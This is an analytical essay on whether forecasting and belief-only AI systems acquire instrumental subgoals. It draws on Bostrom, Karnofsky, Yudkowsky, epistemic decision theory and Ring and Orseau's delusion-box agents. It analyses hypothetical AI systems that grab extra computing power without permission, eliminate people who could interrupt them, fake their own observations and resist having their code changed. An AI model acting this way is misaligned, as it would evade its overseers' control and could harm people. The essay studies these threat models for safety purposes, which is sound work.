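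The same calculation works for forecasts. Suppose a forecaster gives an event a 60% probability. Its expected squared error is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. It could run a simulation that would move the forecast to either 90% or 10%. The possible new forecasts must average to the old one, so the chance of ending up at 90% is 62.5%. The expected error would be 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 either way, so running the simulation reduces the expected error by 0.15.

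The forecaster runs the simulation only if it is expected to reduce error by more than the penalty for the time it takes. If it takes ten hours and the designers have set a penalty of 0.01 per hour, the total penalty is 0.10 and the simulation is worth running. If the forecast then moves to 90%, a second ten-hour simulation that would move it to 99% or 1% would lower the expected error from 0.09 to about 0.01. That reduction of 0.08 is less than the 0.10 penalty, so the forecaster stops and reports 90%.

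Without a penalty for thinking longer, the oracle would have no reason to stop, since an ideal forecaster never expects more information to make its forecast worse. The essayist Gwern Branwen describes the same problem with neural networks in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*. A network trained only to reduce its errors will compute for as long as it can on every problem, so developers penalize it for each extra step.

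A forecaster that follows this rule is more like an agent than the coin program is. It ranks its options by their effects on its later forecasts. It would stop running a simulation if it learned that the simulation had become uninformative, so it passes the causal test that the coin program failed, at least for choices about its own computations.

### When the rule reaches for more hardware

Now suppose a data centre can be rented for 0.05. Running a larger simulation there would move the forecast from 60% to either 99% or 1%.

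| Option | Expected error afterwards | Gain | Cost | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer now | 0.24 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Simulate on its own machine | 0.09 | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| Rent the data centre and simulate there | 0.01 | 0.23 | 0.05 | 0.18 |

A forecasting program that can evaluate all three options will rent the data centre. But the rule doesn't add options by itself. If the program can choose only among simulations on its own processor, it will never evaluate the rental, no matter how fast it runs or how much accuracy renting would add.

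The forecaster's model of the world also has to include its own machine. Suppose it can send messages to the data centre's booking system but models only the weather, not the computers it runs on. It would predict that renting leaves the forecast at 60%, so it would value the rental at −0.05. Similarly, Omohundro's chess robot differs from an ordinary chess program in that the robot's model includes the power switch.

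The table also hides a planning problem, because it lists the rental and the simulation as one option. Booking a data centre doesn't improve any forecast until the program runs something there, so a program that considers only one step at a time would count the price of the booking but none of the benefit.

Designers could limit a forecaster to planning one step ahead, but this would make it less accurate even on its own machine. Suppose it will rain if exactly one of two weather fronts arrives, and each has a 50% chance of arriving. Checking one front leaves the forecast at 50%, while checking both settles the question. A one-step forecaster would calculate no gain from checking either front, so it would keep an expected squared error of 0.25 that two quick checks would have removed. Designers therefore have a good reason, unrelated to hardware, to build in longer planning. The safety of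 the system then depends more on what it can do and what it models.

It also depends on what the designers count as a loss. If the forecaster could take over other people's idle computers, the owners would lose something, but the table's entry for using those computers would be zero unless the designers had included that loss.

### The Solar System as a computer

Bostrom gave the best-known example of this kind in *Superintelligence* (2014), though versions of it are older and may go back to the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky. In the example, an AI's only goal is to evaluate the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. To do this, it turns the Solar System, including the atoms of the people who wanted to know the answer, into computing hardware.

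This case is particularly clean because the AI can't affect whether the hypothesis is true. A forecaster that predicts coin tosses might become more accurate by loading the coin, but this AI can do so only by thinking more or better. It has every option the table's forecaster had and many more. It also knows what it runs on and plans far ahead.

The example still depends heavily on whether the AI is penalized for using resources. Suppose the AI starts out 95% confident that the hypothesis is true. Its expected squared error is 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.0475, so more computing can reduce the expected error by at most that much. If its designers had included even a modest penalty for dismantling planets, it would leave them alone. With no penalty, it would carry on even after finding a proof, because there would always be some chance it had made a mistake. Bostrom's paperclip-maker, which keeps testing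 whether it has really made 32 paperclips, has the same problem.

In November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge proved the hypothesis with Anthropic's AI model Claude, and the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certifies that the proof, 17 million lines of computer code, is correct. The proof did not need anything like a Solar System of hardware, and an AI that was good at comparing plans might have found one that used fewer resources. But Bostrom was describing an AI with one goal, no reason to economize and a free choice of means, not estimating how hard the problem was. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) describes a very different process, in which an expert guided Claude through months of repeated attempts. The proof is therefore weak evidence about what Bostrom's AI would do.

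Yudkowsky treated the proof as a warning. In a comment quoted in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026), he argued that the same methods should make AI very good at anything people can test, including building better AI. His argument is about how capable AI systems will become, which is a separate question from what they will pursue.

The people who checked the proof also had to decide when to stop. Dozens of them compiled the code, and several independent programs checked the result. The Lean and Mathlib communities announced their full confidence in the proof within a day or so of its release. Another hundred checks would have reduced the remaining doubt slightly, but the checkers had other uses for their time, unlike Bostrom's AI.

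### Tools that only display their results

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, thought there was a simple way to get useful answers from a powerful AI without creating an agent. In 2012 he criticised the Singularity Institute, where Yudkowsky worked, for neglecting the difference between tools and agents. *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2* reproduces his argument, which uses Google Maps as its main example. The program scores routes by distance and likely traffic and displays the best one. If the driver doesn't like it, she can change the settings or ignore it.

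Karnofsky described a tool as software that calculates which action would score best on some measure and then shows the result to a person. An agent makes the same calculation but carries out the action. Programmers can separate the calculation from the action in most software, and he expected the same of very advanced AI. He thought it would be a category error to say that such a tool wants anything, and he saw no reason to expect it to deceive its users.

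In *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'* (2012), Yudkowsky responded to Karnofsky's sketch of a program that goes through every possible action, predicts the outcome of each and reports the best. He objected that no program could do this for a hard problem, and that even Google Maps doesn't check every route. Anyone can work out exactly what a given sequence of moves does to a Rubik's Cube, but it took 15 years to prove that at least one position needs 20 moves, and another 15 to find an algorithm that solves every position in 20 or fewer. Yudkowsky argued that a planner that could beat human efforts on such problems would have to do original computer science and write its own code.

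Bostrom later described how that might go wrong, in a passage that Gwern quotes. Sophisticated software might plan its own search, including what to explore first, what data to gather and how to use the available computers. It might then find a plan that begins with getting more computers and eliminating anyone who could interrupt it.

This exposes a gap in Karnofsky's proposal. A route on a screen has no effect until somebody drives it, but the program itself carries out its plans for running the search before it has anything to display, even if those plans concern only its memory and processor time. Showing results on a screen therefore doesn't prevent Bostrom's outcome, though that outcome still requires a search that can affect things outside the program and a model that includes the machine and the people around it.

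The two men also disagreed about the display. Yudkowsky gave the example of Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat Garry Kasparov. A full explanation of why it recommended a move would be a tree of billions of possible continuations. Designers might therefore require explanations that people can understand. But the program would then have to choose among explanations by predicting how people would react to each one, which means ranking its outputs by their consequences.

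A commenter had suggested that this could go wrong when a patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The AI might tell him that he will certainly die soon, leading him to kill himself. This would meet his request by ending the disease without any spending on treatment.

Karnofsky responded with a version of AIXI that would calculate the best policy, print it by a fixed method and use its probabilities to answer questions about the policy's effects. People would study the output and adjust the program until the policy looked safe. Because the printing method would be fixed, the program would not choose words for their effect on the reader. Yudkowsky replied that AIXI's hypotheses are programs that predict its sense data, and nobody would know what their internal parts referred to. A fixed method might be safe but print something no human could use.

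A belief-only system avoids much of this second dispute, because it doesn't recommend actions and so has none to explain. Yudkowsky's point about the search still applies, because finding a good probability can be as hard as finding a good plan.

### Subtasks or subgoals?

Some readers rejected the way *Dreams of Friendliness* uses the word "subgoal". They argued that a toaster doesn't need a goal to make toast, because making toast is all it can do, and that the same could be true of a very complicated system that answers questions. On this view, the steps such a system takes are subtasks, because a system without goals can't have subgoals.

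We can test this, even though it sounds like a dispute about words. A subtask is a step that a program carries out because its instructions include it, and a subgoal is a step that it carries out because the step helps. A program with a subgoal should drop the step if it stops helping, and look for another way if the step is blocked. A payroll program that sorts names before printing them will sort them even if they are already in order, so sorting is a subtask for that program.

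Route planners are more complex. Many use a method called A*, which keeps a list of partly explored routes. For each route, it adds the distance covered so far to the straight-line distance remaining, then extends the route with the lowest total. Suppose the northern route has covered 10 km and has 12 km remaining in a straight line, while the southern route has covered 14 km and has 5 km remaining. The totals are 22 km and 19 km, so the planner extends the southern route. If a bridge on that route turns out to be closed and the detour raises its total to 25 km, the planner returns to the northern route.

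The planner has dropped a line of search that no longer helped and switched to a better one. Exploring the southern route was therefore a subgoal by the test above. So the objection is wrong if it means that programs only ever follow fixed subtasks when they decide how to think.

But the planner never tries to get a faster processor, even though that would also help it finish sooner, because it can only consider roads on its map. Yudkowsky was right that choosing how to think can produce subgoals, but these need not include the dangerous ones. To judge whether they will, we need to know how widely a system looks for alternatives when its usual methods fail.

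As with the coin program's silence, behaviour alone may not show whether a system has a goal. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) asks how we can distinguish having a goal from having the possibility of achieving it. To test a trained network, an experimenter might have to offer it the chance to rent a data centre and see what it does. Its training would affect whether its habits of managing computation extend to the outside world.

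### Why developers turn tools into agents

Gwern argues, partly on economic grounds, that even if tools are safer, people will replace them with agents because agents perform better. If a human supervisor accounts for half the delay in a trading system's decisions, improving the software can at most double the system's speed, but removing the supervisor lifts that limit. YouTube gained from a similar change when it began choosing recommendations for their later effects on viewers instead of just predicting the next video. The work's lead author called it YouTube's largest improvement from a single launch in two years.

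Gwern also claims, more surprisingly, that agents will be better at forming beliefs. Suppose a system has to find a material's melting point to within a thousandth of the possible range. It would need on the order of a thousand measurements at random temperatures, but only about ten if it could choose each temperature to halve the remaining range. Neural networks similarly benefit from choosing which parts of an image to examine, how long to work on a problem and which examples to learn from. The Go program AlphaGo first learned to predict human moves, then became superhuman by playing against itself.

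Gwern adds a short proof that the best agent must be at least as good as the best tool, because an agent can always choose to do nothing except answer questions. The proof is correct, but it doesn't show how large the advantage is or which actions produce it. Looking at part of an image more closely is an action only inside the program, while ordering a measurement from a laboratory changes something outside it. A belief-only system can do the first without being able to do the second. It can also report which measurement would be most useful and leave people or separate software to decide whether to make it.

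Gwern would reply that there is no sharp boundary between a program and its environment, only many layers, and that the program can do more with each layer it controls. That is a good reason to expect developers to keep adding options, but the incentive belongs to the developers. The tools in the essay's title "want" to be agents only in the sense that their owners would profit from making them agents. Eric Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) disputes even this, arguing that narrow tools will win economically despite the advantages of agency.

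### Does research require goals?

A further argument is that nobody could keep goals out of a system that does long, difficult research. An earlier essay, *Ability to solve long horizon tasks correlates with wanting*, argues that succeeding at such tasks means continuing to aim at a target despite many kinds of obstacles, which from the outside looks like wanting something. *Early stage goal-directednesss* applies this idea to research. Someone who works on an open-ended problem for months keeps noticing smaller problems, setting new goals and finding new ways to reach them. If an AI can do this well enough to replace a researcher, the argument goes, it is already strongly goal-directed.

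The essay uses Sable, a fictional AI from Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Sable is working on a hard mathematical problem. Through training, it has come to tend not to disobey or escape, but it also tends to try new strategies when it seems likely to fail. Suppose the methods it knows need a billion units of computing power and it has a million. It must either invent a better method or get more computing power. Taking more than its developers intended would help it solve the problem they gave it, so it might do so before it has any goal of its own. With more resources and time to reflect, it might then notice conflicts among its goals, resolve them, and find that the resulting goals differ from what humans want.

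The essay began as a reply to a critic who said that being good at pursuing many goals doesn't give a system a unified goal of its own. Another commenter argued that when rules of thumb conflict, a trained system should fall back on more robust ones, because developers might train it to imitate people, or reward it for good reasoning or good results, and each of these should favour robust rules. The author replied that the essay's argument was about surprising methods, not random final goals. On a hard problem the obvious methods have already failed, so any method that works will be less obvious.

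This answer is a large concession about final goals, but it doesn't refute the first part of the story. "Find the bottleneck and remove it" is a robust rule, and following it leads directly to the hardware. The commenter also accepted that rewarding results favours whatever rules reliably produce a high score, which could include taking extra computing power if nobody notices or objects.

But Sable's two tendencies conflict only because it can get more computing power. If it could affect only its own calculations, the same persistence would lead it to look for better methods, which is what its developers wanted. The argument gives a good reason to expect capable researchers to have subgoals, which become dangerous when the system can affect more than its own thinking.

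Recent work in mathematics suggests that a person can supply some of the persistence, but may not always need to. Torres cites a report that contrasts Alpöge's months of guided work on the Riemann hypothesis with 377 results that OpenAI released in October 2026, most of which came from a single prompt. Thinking is unusually easy to separate from acting in mathematics, because a proof requires no new observations. A biologist's AI would eventually need new experiments. If it only formed beliefs, it could say which experiment would teach it most, but it would have to wait for someone to run it, while a competing AI that controlled the laboratory could run the experiment itself.

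## Systems that choose whatever makes them accurate

A forecaster that rents a data centre to run simulations chooses how to think, but the simulations still determine what it believes. A system could also choose its beliefs, adopting whichever will turn out to be most accurate. This usually makes no difference, because believing something rarely affects whether it is true. But when beliefs do have effects, a system that maximises accuracy may believe things it has conclusive evidence against.

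### A bribe paid in true beliefs

The philosopher Hilary Greaves showed this in "Epistemic Decision Theory" (2013) with an example called Imps. Konek and Levinstein later worked through it in detail in *The Foundations of Epistemic Decision Theory* (2017). Emily is walking through a garden, and a child is playing in front of her. Ten more children are in a summerhouse nearby. They can read her mind, and each comes out with probability 1 − y/2, where y is her confidence that the first child is there. If her confidence is zero, all ten come out. If she is certain, each comes out with probability 1/2.

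Emily has to form a belief about each of the eleven children. She knows the rule, so once she has settled on y, her best estimate for each child in the summerhouse is 1 − y/2. If we add up the squared errors, her expected total is

(1 − y)^2 + 10 × (y/2) × (1 − y/2) = 1 + 3y − 1.5y^2

The first term is her error about the child she can see, and the second is her expected error about the others. If Emily believes the truth (y = 1), the total is 2.5, all of it from uncertainty about the summerhouse. If she is 50% confident, the total is about 2.1. If she is certain that the child isn't there (y = 0), the total is 1, the lowest possible, because she is completely wrong about one child but certain and right about the other ten.

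With n children in the summerhouse, believing the truth gives a total inaccuracy of n/4 and denying it always gives 1, so denial is more accurate overall only if there are at least five children. The threshold differs for other measures of accuracy, but Konek and Levinstein accept that for any measure, someone could construct a case in which denial is more accurate.

Emily would adopt the false belief for what it leads to, and she would have no use for it if the children stopped reading her mind. Holding it is therefore an instrumental subgoal, although she does nothing in the example except form beliefs. Her beliefs can have this effect only because someone else can read them, and nobody can read the coin program's beliefs.

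Greaves used the example to challenge accuracy-first epistemology. On this philosophical view, accuracy is the fundamental good for beliefs, and the rules of rational belief, including Bayes' rule, are binding because following them is a good way to form accurate beliefs. If the view implies that Emily should deny what she can plainly see, then either it is wrong or it needs a better account of what it means to pursue accuracy.

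### Can one belief pay for others?

Berker (2013), in *Epistemic Teleology and the Separateness of Propositions*, argues against accepting one false belief to gain many true ones. In his example, a scientist who has concluded that God does not exist wants a grant from a religious organisation that funds only believers, and he is too bad a liar to pretend. If he came to believe in God, he would get the grant, and his research would give him many new true beliefs and correct many false ones. By his own reckoning, adopting one false belief would make his beliefs much more accurate overall.

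Berker expects most people to agree that the belief would still be unjustified. He argues that when we assess a belief in one proposition, its effect on the accuracy of beliefs in other propositions is irrelevant. He calls this the epistemic separateness of propositions, after the complaint that utilitarians ignore the separateness of persons when they would sacrifice one person to benefit several others.

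One reply is to count only the accuracy of the beliefs a person holds right now. This excludes the discoveries the scientist would make with the grant, but it doesn't resolve Imps, because Emily holds all eleven beliefs at once. Another reply is to ignore any accuracy that a belief produces by causing something else. Berker objects that if accuracy is the goal, the goal itself doesn't explain why accuracy produced this way shouldn't count.

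Other philosophers doubt that the analogy with persons can support a ban on trade-offs. Sharadin argues in *Epistemic Consequentialism* that the analogy fails to support a ban if we model it closely on the moral idea, and fails even more clearly if we don't spell it out. *A Defence of Epistemic Consequentialism* argues that Berker's objections don't undermine reliabilism. Reliabilists assess a belief by whether the process that produced it tends to produce true beliefs.

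Whatever its merits as a theory of rationality, separateness suggests that designers should grade each answer only by its own error. Emily would then choose y to minimise (1 − y)^2 alone, so she would believe that the child is there. But this rule doesn't help when a belief affects whether it is itself true.

Carr gives an example of that kind in *Epistemic Utility Theory and the Aim of Belief*. Your yoga teacher, who is never wrong, tells you that your chance of managing a handstand will equal your confidence that you will manage it. If your confidence is y, your expected squared error is y × (1 − y). That is 0.25 if you are 50% confident, but zero if you are certain of success or failure. Maximising accuracy therefore rules out every moderate belief, even though the example involves only one proposition and so offers no way to trade accuracy about one proposition for accuracy about another.

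Carr finds this absurd. What the teacher said is symmetrical between success and failure, so it seems reasonable to remain unsure. It would be strange if the same evidence supported complete confidence in either outcome but not anything in between.

### Fit and effect

The dispute comes down to one term in a formula. Let c(w) be the probability that someone currently gives to a possible state of the world w, and let I(p, w) be the error of a set of beliefs p if w is the actual state. There are two ways to calculate how much error to expect from p:

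fit: add up c(w) × I(p, w) over all w

effect: add up c(w if p were adopted) × I(p, w) over all w

The first calculation holds the world fixed and asks how well p matches it. The second lets the world change in response to p. They agree whenever beliefs make no difference to the facts, which is why philosophers could use the first for years without asking which one they meant. For an Emily who currently believes the truth, they disagree sharply:

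| Beliefs that Emily might hold | Expected error by fit | Expected error by effect |
|---|---|---|
| The child is there; each of the others has a 50% chance of coming out | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| The child is not there; all the others will come out | 6 | 1 |

The total expected error is 6 because being certain about any of the ten other children has an expected error of 0.5 when their chances are held at 50%. Those ten errors add up to 5, and denying that the visible child is there adds 1.

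Konek and Levinstein hold that both calculations are legitimate but answer different questions. The effect formula is right for the act of adopting a belief, because an action is good if it makes the world a certain way. Beliefs have a different direction of fit. They are good if they match the world, so the fit formula is right for the belief itself, and only this formula determines whether a belief is rational. Suppose Emily has taken the bribe. She has conclusive evidence that the child is in front of her and knows that the other ten are coming out, so she can see that being certain of all eleven would be more accurate than her current beliefs. On their view, this makes her irrational, even though half the children would probably stay inside if she changed her mind.

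They compare Emily to someone choosing a birthday present for his partner. He could buy socks and give her a pill that makes her want socks, or he could pay attention to what she already wants. The pill may well produce the better match between present and desire, but it does so by changing her desire to fit the present, when he should be choosing a present to fit her desire.

Carr agrees that beliefs should match the world rather than change it, but thinks this answer has a drawback. Someone who is 50% confident about the handstand knows that complete confidence would turn out to be perfectly accurate. Yet the fit formula gives complete confidence an expected error of 0.5, against 0.25 for staying at 50%, because it counts failures that couldn't happen to a completely confident person. Carr concludes that the formula doesn't measure how accurate beliefs would be if someone held them. Its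 defenders therefore can't justify it by saying that rational people aim at accuracy, and need another justification.

Pursuing accuracy by effect also has a drawback, because it can favor beliefs that break the laws of probability. In another version of the example, you will manage the handstand if and only if your confidence is 50% or less. If you obey the laws of probability, your best option is to give success and failure 50% each, for a total error of 0.5. But if you give success 50% and failure zero, you succeed with a total error of only 0.25. Michael Caie, whose argument Carr discusses, accepts that people should break the laws of probability in such cases. Konek and Levinstein say of a very similar case that every available belief is irrational, and they blame this on the world being cruel.

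Carr seems right that the fit formula needs a justification other than the pursuit of accuracy, but for an engineer, wanting a safe system is such a justification. The coin program minimises its score with the tosses held fixed, so it assesses beliefs by fit and has no reason to influence anything. A system that used the effect formula would rank its beliefs by their consequences, which is the second of the four conditions for instrumental subgoals. The two systems would hold the same beliefs in almost every test, because the formulas differ only where beliefs have effects.

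The effect formula can also evaluate actions, not just beliefs. Konek and Levinstein point out that it applies just as well to building the Large Hadron Collider, reading your sister's diary or choosing a breakfast cereal, since each affects how accurate you will be.

### The delusion box

Ring and Orseau, in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011), examined a system that chooses ordinary actions by such a standard. Their agents are variations on AIXI. At each step, an agent takes an action and receives an observation. Like AIXI, it bases its predictions on every environment that a computer could simulate. It then picks the action with the highest value, calculated like this:

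value of an action = average value of the histories it could lead to, weighted by their probabilities

value of a history = (weight of this step × utility of the history so far) + value of the best next action

The second line refers back to the first, so the agent plans ahead and assumes that it will go on choosing well. Ring and Orseau compared four agents that differ only in their utility and in how they weight future steps:

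- A reinforcement-learning agent receives a reward as part of each observation, and its utility is that reward.
- A goal-seeking agent gets 1 when its observations show that it has reached a set goal, and it prefers to get there soon.
- A prediction-seeking agent gets 1 each time it correctly predicts its next observation.
- A knowledge-seeking agent does better the more possible worlds its observations have ruled out by some later time.

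Of the four agents, the prediction-seeking agent is the closest to a belief-only system with accuracy as its goal. Its predictions are honest because it always predicts the observation it considers most probable. It tries to make those predictions come true only through its actions.

Ring and Orseau then gave the agents a "delusion box", meaning any mechanism that lets an agent alter its observations before it receives them. A robot that could tape a photograph over its camera would have a simple one. In the model, one part of each action affects the world, and the other is a short program that the box runs on the next observation. At the start, this program leaves observations unchanged.

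Suppose the prediction-seeking agent watches 1,000 tosses of a fair coin and earns a point for each correct prediction. However clever it is, it will get about 500 points. If it programs the box to show heads every time, it will get 1,000. It could also get 1,000 by replacing the coin with a two-headed one, but that works only for coin tosses, while the box works on everything the agent might observe.

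The agent has to discover the box first. Ring and Orseau argue that it will do so quickly, because each wrong prediction rules out at least half of the remaining possibilities, measured by probability. For example, suppose worlds that contain some kind of box have a combined prior probability of 1/8, while the agent's exact world has a prior probability of 1/1024. The agent needs about three mistakes to become convinced it has a box, but about ten to work out exactly which world it is in. It will therefore know enough to stop observing the world long before it has learned what the world is like.

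The reinforcement-learning agent also uses the box, to give itself the maximum reward. Ring and Orseau calculated that if it expects an average reward of r without the box, it will use the box once it thinks the probability that one exists is above 1/(2 − r), if not sooner. For an average reward of 0.5, that threshold is two thirds. This agent can fake its reward and leave its other observations alone, so it still sees the world. The prediction-seeking agent can no longer see the world, because it has to replace everything it might fail to predict.

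The knowledge-seeking agent has the opposite interest, because it learns nothing from a constant stream of heads after the first few. In the example above, the most it can learn from the box is that it lives in one of the worlds with a box, so the probability of the remaining possibilities can't fall below 1/8, whereas real observations can bring it down towards 1/1024. Ring and Orseau conclude that the optimal version of this agent, which plans with full knowledge of how its world works, will not consistently use the box. They expect similar behavior from a version that has to learn how its world works.

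Ring and Orseau call their results "statements" supported by "arguments" and give proofs only where they can. Their agents have unlimited computing power, so no one could build them, and Ring and Orseau assume that each agent has already explored enough to take the box into account. But the argument about the coin doesn't depend much on these assumptions, because a far weaker planner would also choose 1,000 points over 500 if it understood both options.

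The agent's honest predictions don't prevent the problem, which comes entirely from the part that chooses actions. Without that part, the agent would still predict each toss as well as anyone can, and would still be wrong half the time. A short-sighted agent that cared only about its next prediction would still use the box immediately, because it would prefer a certain point to an average of half a point.

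### Why the predictor wants to survive

The agents in the first half of the paper can't be harmed, so they lose nothing by blinding themselves. In the second half, Ring and Orseau put each agent's code inside the environment, where both the agent and the environment can read and rewrite it. An agent whose code changes may no longer pursue its original utility, which Ring and Orseau treat as a kind of death.

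For comparison, they define a survival agent, which scores 1 at each step if its code is still the original and 0 otherwise. This agent can be extremely cautious. If it suspects that an action would delete its code even for one step, it may never try that action again, so it may never learn whether it was right.

They then consider a simple case in which the prediction-seeking agent's code can only be replaced by that of a "simpleton", which always takes the same action and lets the real observations through. While the original code is running, the agent can use the box to keep making correct predictions indefinitely. Once the simpleton takes over, the agent's observations come from the complicated real world again and its predictions start to fail. To maximise its long-run accuracy, the agent must therefore prevent the change, as the survival agent would.

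The coin shows how much survival is worth to the agent. If the agent can run the box for 1,000 steps, it scores 1,000. If something overwrites its code after 200 steps, it scores 200 plus about half a point for each of the remaining 800 steps. That totals about 600, so it loses about 400 points. Nobody gave it a preference for its own code, and it would have no use for that code if the simpleton could run the box just as well.

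But a blind agent can't see danger coming. Ring and Orseau call this the "cruel dilemma" of the prediction-seeking agent, because learning about threats means making prediction errors. If the agent turns off the box for 50 steps to look around, it loses about 25 points, which is worthwhile if doing so lowers the chance of losing 400 points by more than about 6 percentage points. Ring and Orseau suggest that the goal-seeking agent, which faces a similar choice, might first find a safe state by hiding, negotiating or eliminating threats, and only then turn on the box. A prediction-seeking agent with the same options would have the same reason to use them.

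This is Omohundro's argument about the chess robot, with accuracy as the goal instead of winning. A myopic agent would still use the box but would have no reason to protect its code.

Ring and Orseau reach a stronger conclusion about reinforcement learning. In a similar simple case, with only two possible programs, the optimal reinforcement-learning agent behaves exactly like the survival agent, because it can still see threats while faking its reward. They suggest the same would happen more generally, but such a small case is limited evidence for a general claim.

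The knowledge-seeking agent also has reason to survive, since it must remain intelligent to choose informative actions. But it has to keep exploring the world, because an agent that hid in a safe place forever would keep its code and learn nothing. Ring and Orseau conclude that this agent behaves as its designers intended and may be the best basis for a general AI. That is a reason to prefer it only if the designers intended the right thing. An agent that values knowledge above everything has the usual reasons to acquire power, and its utility function gives no weight to the people its experiments might harm.

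### Knowledge and noise

The knowledge-seeking agent's utility rises as the history it has seen becomes less probable. In a world with real chance, random noise makes every history improbable, so the agent would keep gaining utility forever from watching flips of a coin it already knows to be fair, even though they teach it nothing about the coin.

In 2013, Orseau, Tor Lattimore and Marcus Hutter changed the utility to fix this. Their agent values an observation by how much it changes the agent's beliefs about which world it is in, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence between its beliefs after the observation and before it. Suppose it can toss either a coin it knows is fair or a second coin that is equally likely to be fair or two-headed. A toss of the known coin has 1 bit of uncertainty. The second coin lands heads with probability 0.75, so its next toss has only 0.81 bits. An agent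 that sought surprise would therefore choose the known coin, though it would learn nothing from the toss. A toss of the second coin provides 0.31 bits of information on average about which kind of coin it is, so the new agent would toss that one and stop valuing its tosses once it knew the answer.

Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter showed that their agent doesn't mistake noise for information and that it learns to predict even the consequences of actions it does not take. It also avoids traps it could never escape, because an agent stuck in a trap would stop learning. So the change stops the agent from seeking out noise but leaves it with something close to self-preservation, for the same reason as before.

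### Active inference and the dark room

Some neuroscientists describe all behaviour as an attempt to reduce prediction error. On their theory, called active inference, an organism can respond to a mismatch between what it predicts and what it senses by changing either its prediction or the world. If this theory is right, the distinction between systems that only predict and systems that act may seem less clear than it did with the coin program, which could only change its estimate.

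But the prediction error in these theories includes a goal. As *Math for AI safety* explains, an active-inference agent has a "goal distribution", a probability distribution over the observations it would like to receive. The agent scores each plan as follows, and lower scores are better:

score = expected surprise, measured against the goal distribution − information the agent expects to gain

Surprise here is the negative logarithm of a probability, so less probable observations are more surprising. An animal whose goal distribution puts nearly all its probability on a body temperature of 37°C finds cold surprising and looks for warmth. Any bounded utility function over observations can be turned into a goal distribution, so the theory can describe an agent that wants almost anything. Such an agent isn't a belief-only system, even if its goals are called predictions.

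The best-known objection to the theory is that an agent that only wanted to avoid surprise would find a dark, quiet room and stay there. This is the same problem as Ring and Orseau's delusion box, except that the agent uses a real room instead of faked observations. The two standard replies correspond to the two parts of the score. Organisms have goals that a dark room doesn't satisfy, and they also value information, which a dark room doesn't provide. Karl Friston, who developed the theory, and his colleagues have defended the first reply by pointing out that creatures like us don't expect to spend our lives in dark rooms.

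We can test the replies on a small example. An agent can enter a dark room, where it will certainly see darkness, or a garden, where it will see one of four equally likely sights. Each sight reveals exactly which of four states the garden is in. Let the agent's goal distribution give darkness a probability of 1/16 and share the rest equally among the four sights. In bits, the scores are:

| What the agent minimises | Dark room | Garden |
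|---|---|---|
| Surprise against its own predictions | 0 | 2 |
| Surprise against its own predictions, minus information | 0 | 0 |
| Surprise against its goal distribution | 4 | 2.1 |
| Surprise against its goal distribution, minus information | 4 | 0.1 |

In the first row, the agent stays in the dark room, as the objection predicts. In the second, valuing information only makes the garden tie with the dark room, because every bit the agent learns from the garden is also a bit it failed to predict. If the sights were at all blurred, the agent would learn less than 2 bits from them and would go back to the dark room. An agent that measures surprise against its own predictions can therefore never do better than the dark room, even with a bonus for information. The third row shows that a goal distribution is enough to bring the agent outside.

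The information term is still useful for planning. The one-step forecaster calculated no gain from checking just one of the two weather fronts. An active-inference agent would value the same check for the 1 bit of information it gives about the fronts, and would then have a reason to check the second. *Math for AI safety* describes valuing information directly as a substitute that takes less computation than the long-range planning that would otherwise reveal its value. The drawback is that the agent then values information for its own sake, whether or not it ever helps with a forecast.

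*Active Inference Agency Formalization, Metrics, and Convergence Assessments* (Kapelko, 2026) argues that active inference accounts for the classic instrumental subgoals. It describes an agent as balancing curiosity with "empowerment", which measures how much the agent's actions can determine what it will sense later. An agent has 2 bits of empowerment if its four possible actions reliably lead to four different results, and none if it has only one possible action. The paper attributes resource acquisition to empowerment, and self-preservation to both curiosity and empowerment.

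This is a classification rather than a derivation, and Kapelko concedes that its definition of an agent has "rather weak formal grounds". It also assumes much of what it is supposed to explain, since an agent that values control over its future will obviously value resources. Reducing prediction error does not by itself require an agent to value either. The agent in the dark room already predicts perfectly, and if the room is safe and the door is locked, being able to open the door would not improve its predictions.

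## A forecaster whose forecasts change the outcome

The agent in the dark room got perfect predictions by choosing where to sit. A forecaster that only publishes probabilities can't choose a room, but it can still influence events if people read its forecasts. A forecast of heavy traffic sends drivers onto other roads, and a forecast of a bank run can start one. Publishing a forecast is therefore a kind of action, and an accuracy score can reward a forecaster for using its influence to make its forecasts come true.

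### Why honest forecasts normally score best

A scoring rule grades a forecast after the event. It is proper if forecasters can't expect a better grade than the one they get by reporting the probability they believe, and strictly proper if every other report has a worse expected grade. Squared error is strictly proper. If an event's true chance is q and the forecast is p, the expected error is

(p − q)^2 + q × (1 − q)

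The first term measures how far the forecast is from the true probability. The second measures how unpredictable the event is, and is largest when q is 50%. For an event with a 25% chance, the second term is 0.1875 whatever the forecast. A forecast of 25% adds nothing, while a forecast of 10% adds 0.0225, so the forecaster does best by reporting the true probability.

This argument assumes that q stays the same whatever the forecast is. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) points out that John McCarthy stated this assumption explicitly in a 1956 paper. Most later work on scoring rules also makes it.

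### When readers react

Economists noticed that the assumption can fail. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) traces the problem to Oskar Morgenstern, who argued in 1928 that accurate economic forecasts are generally impossible because publishing them can make them false. In 1954, Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani proved that a forecast can influence an outcome and still be right. Machine learning researchers use the term "performative prediction" for a prediction that changes what it predicts. According to *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), the name comes from "performative utterances" in the philosophy of language, such as promises, which perform an action when spoken.

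Suppose a newspaper publishes a weekly forecast of the chance of a fuel shortage in a town. Readers who expect a shortage fill their tanks, which makes one more likely. If the forecast is p, the actual chance is 0.1 + 0.6p.

| Forecast | Chance of a shortage once people read it | Squared gap between the two | Unpredictability | Expected error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10% | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
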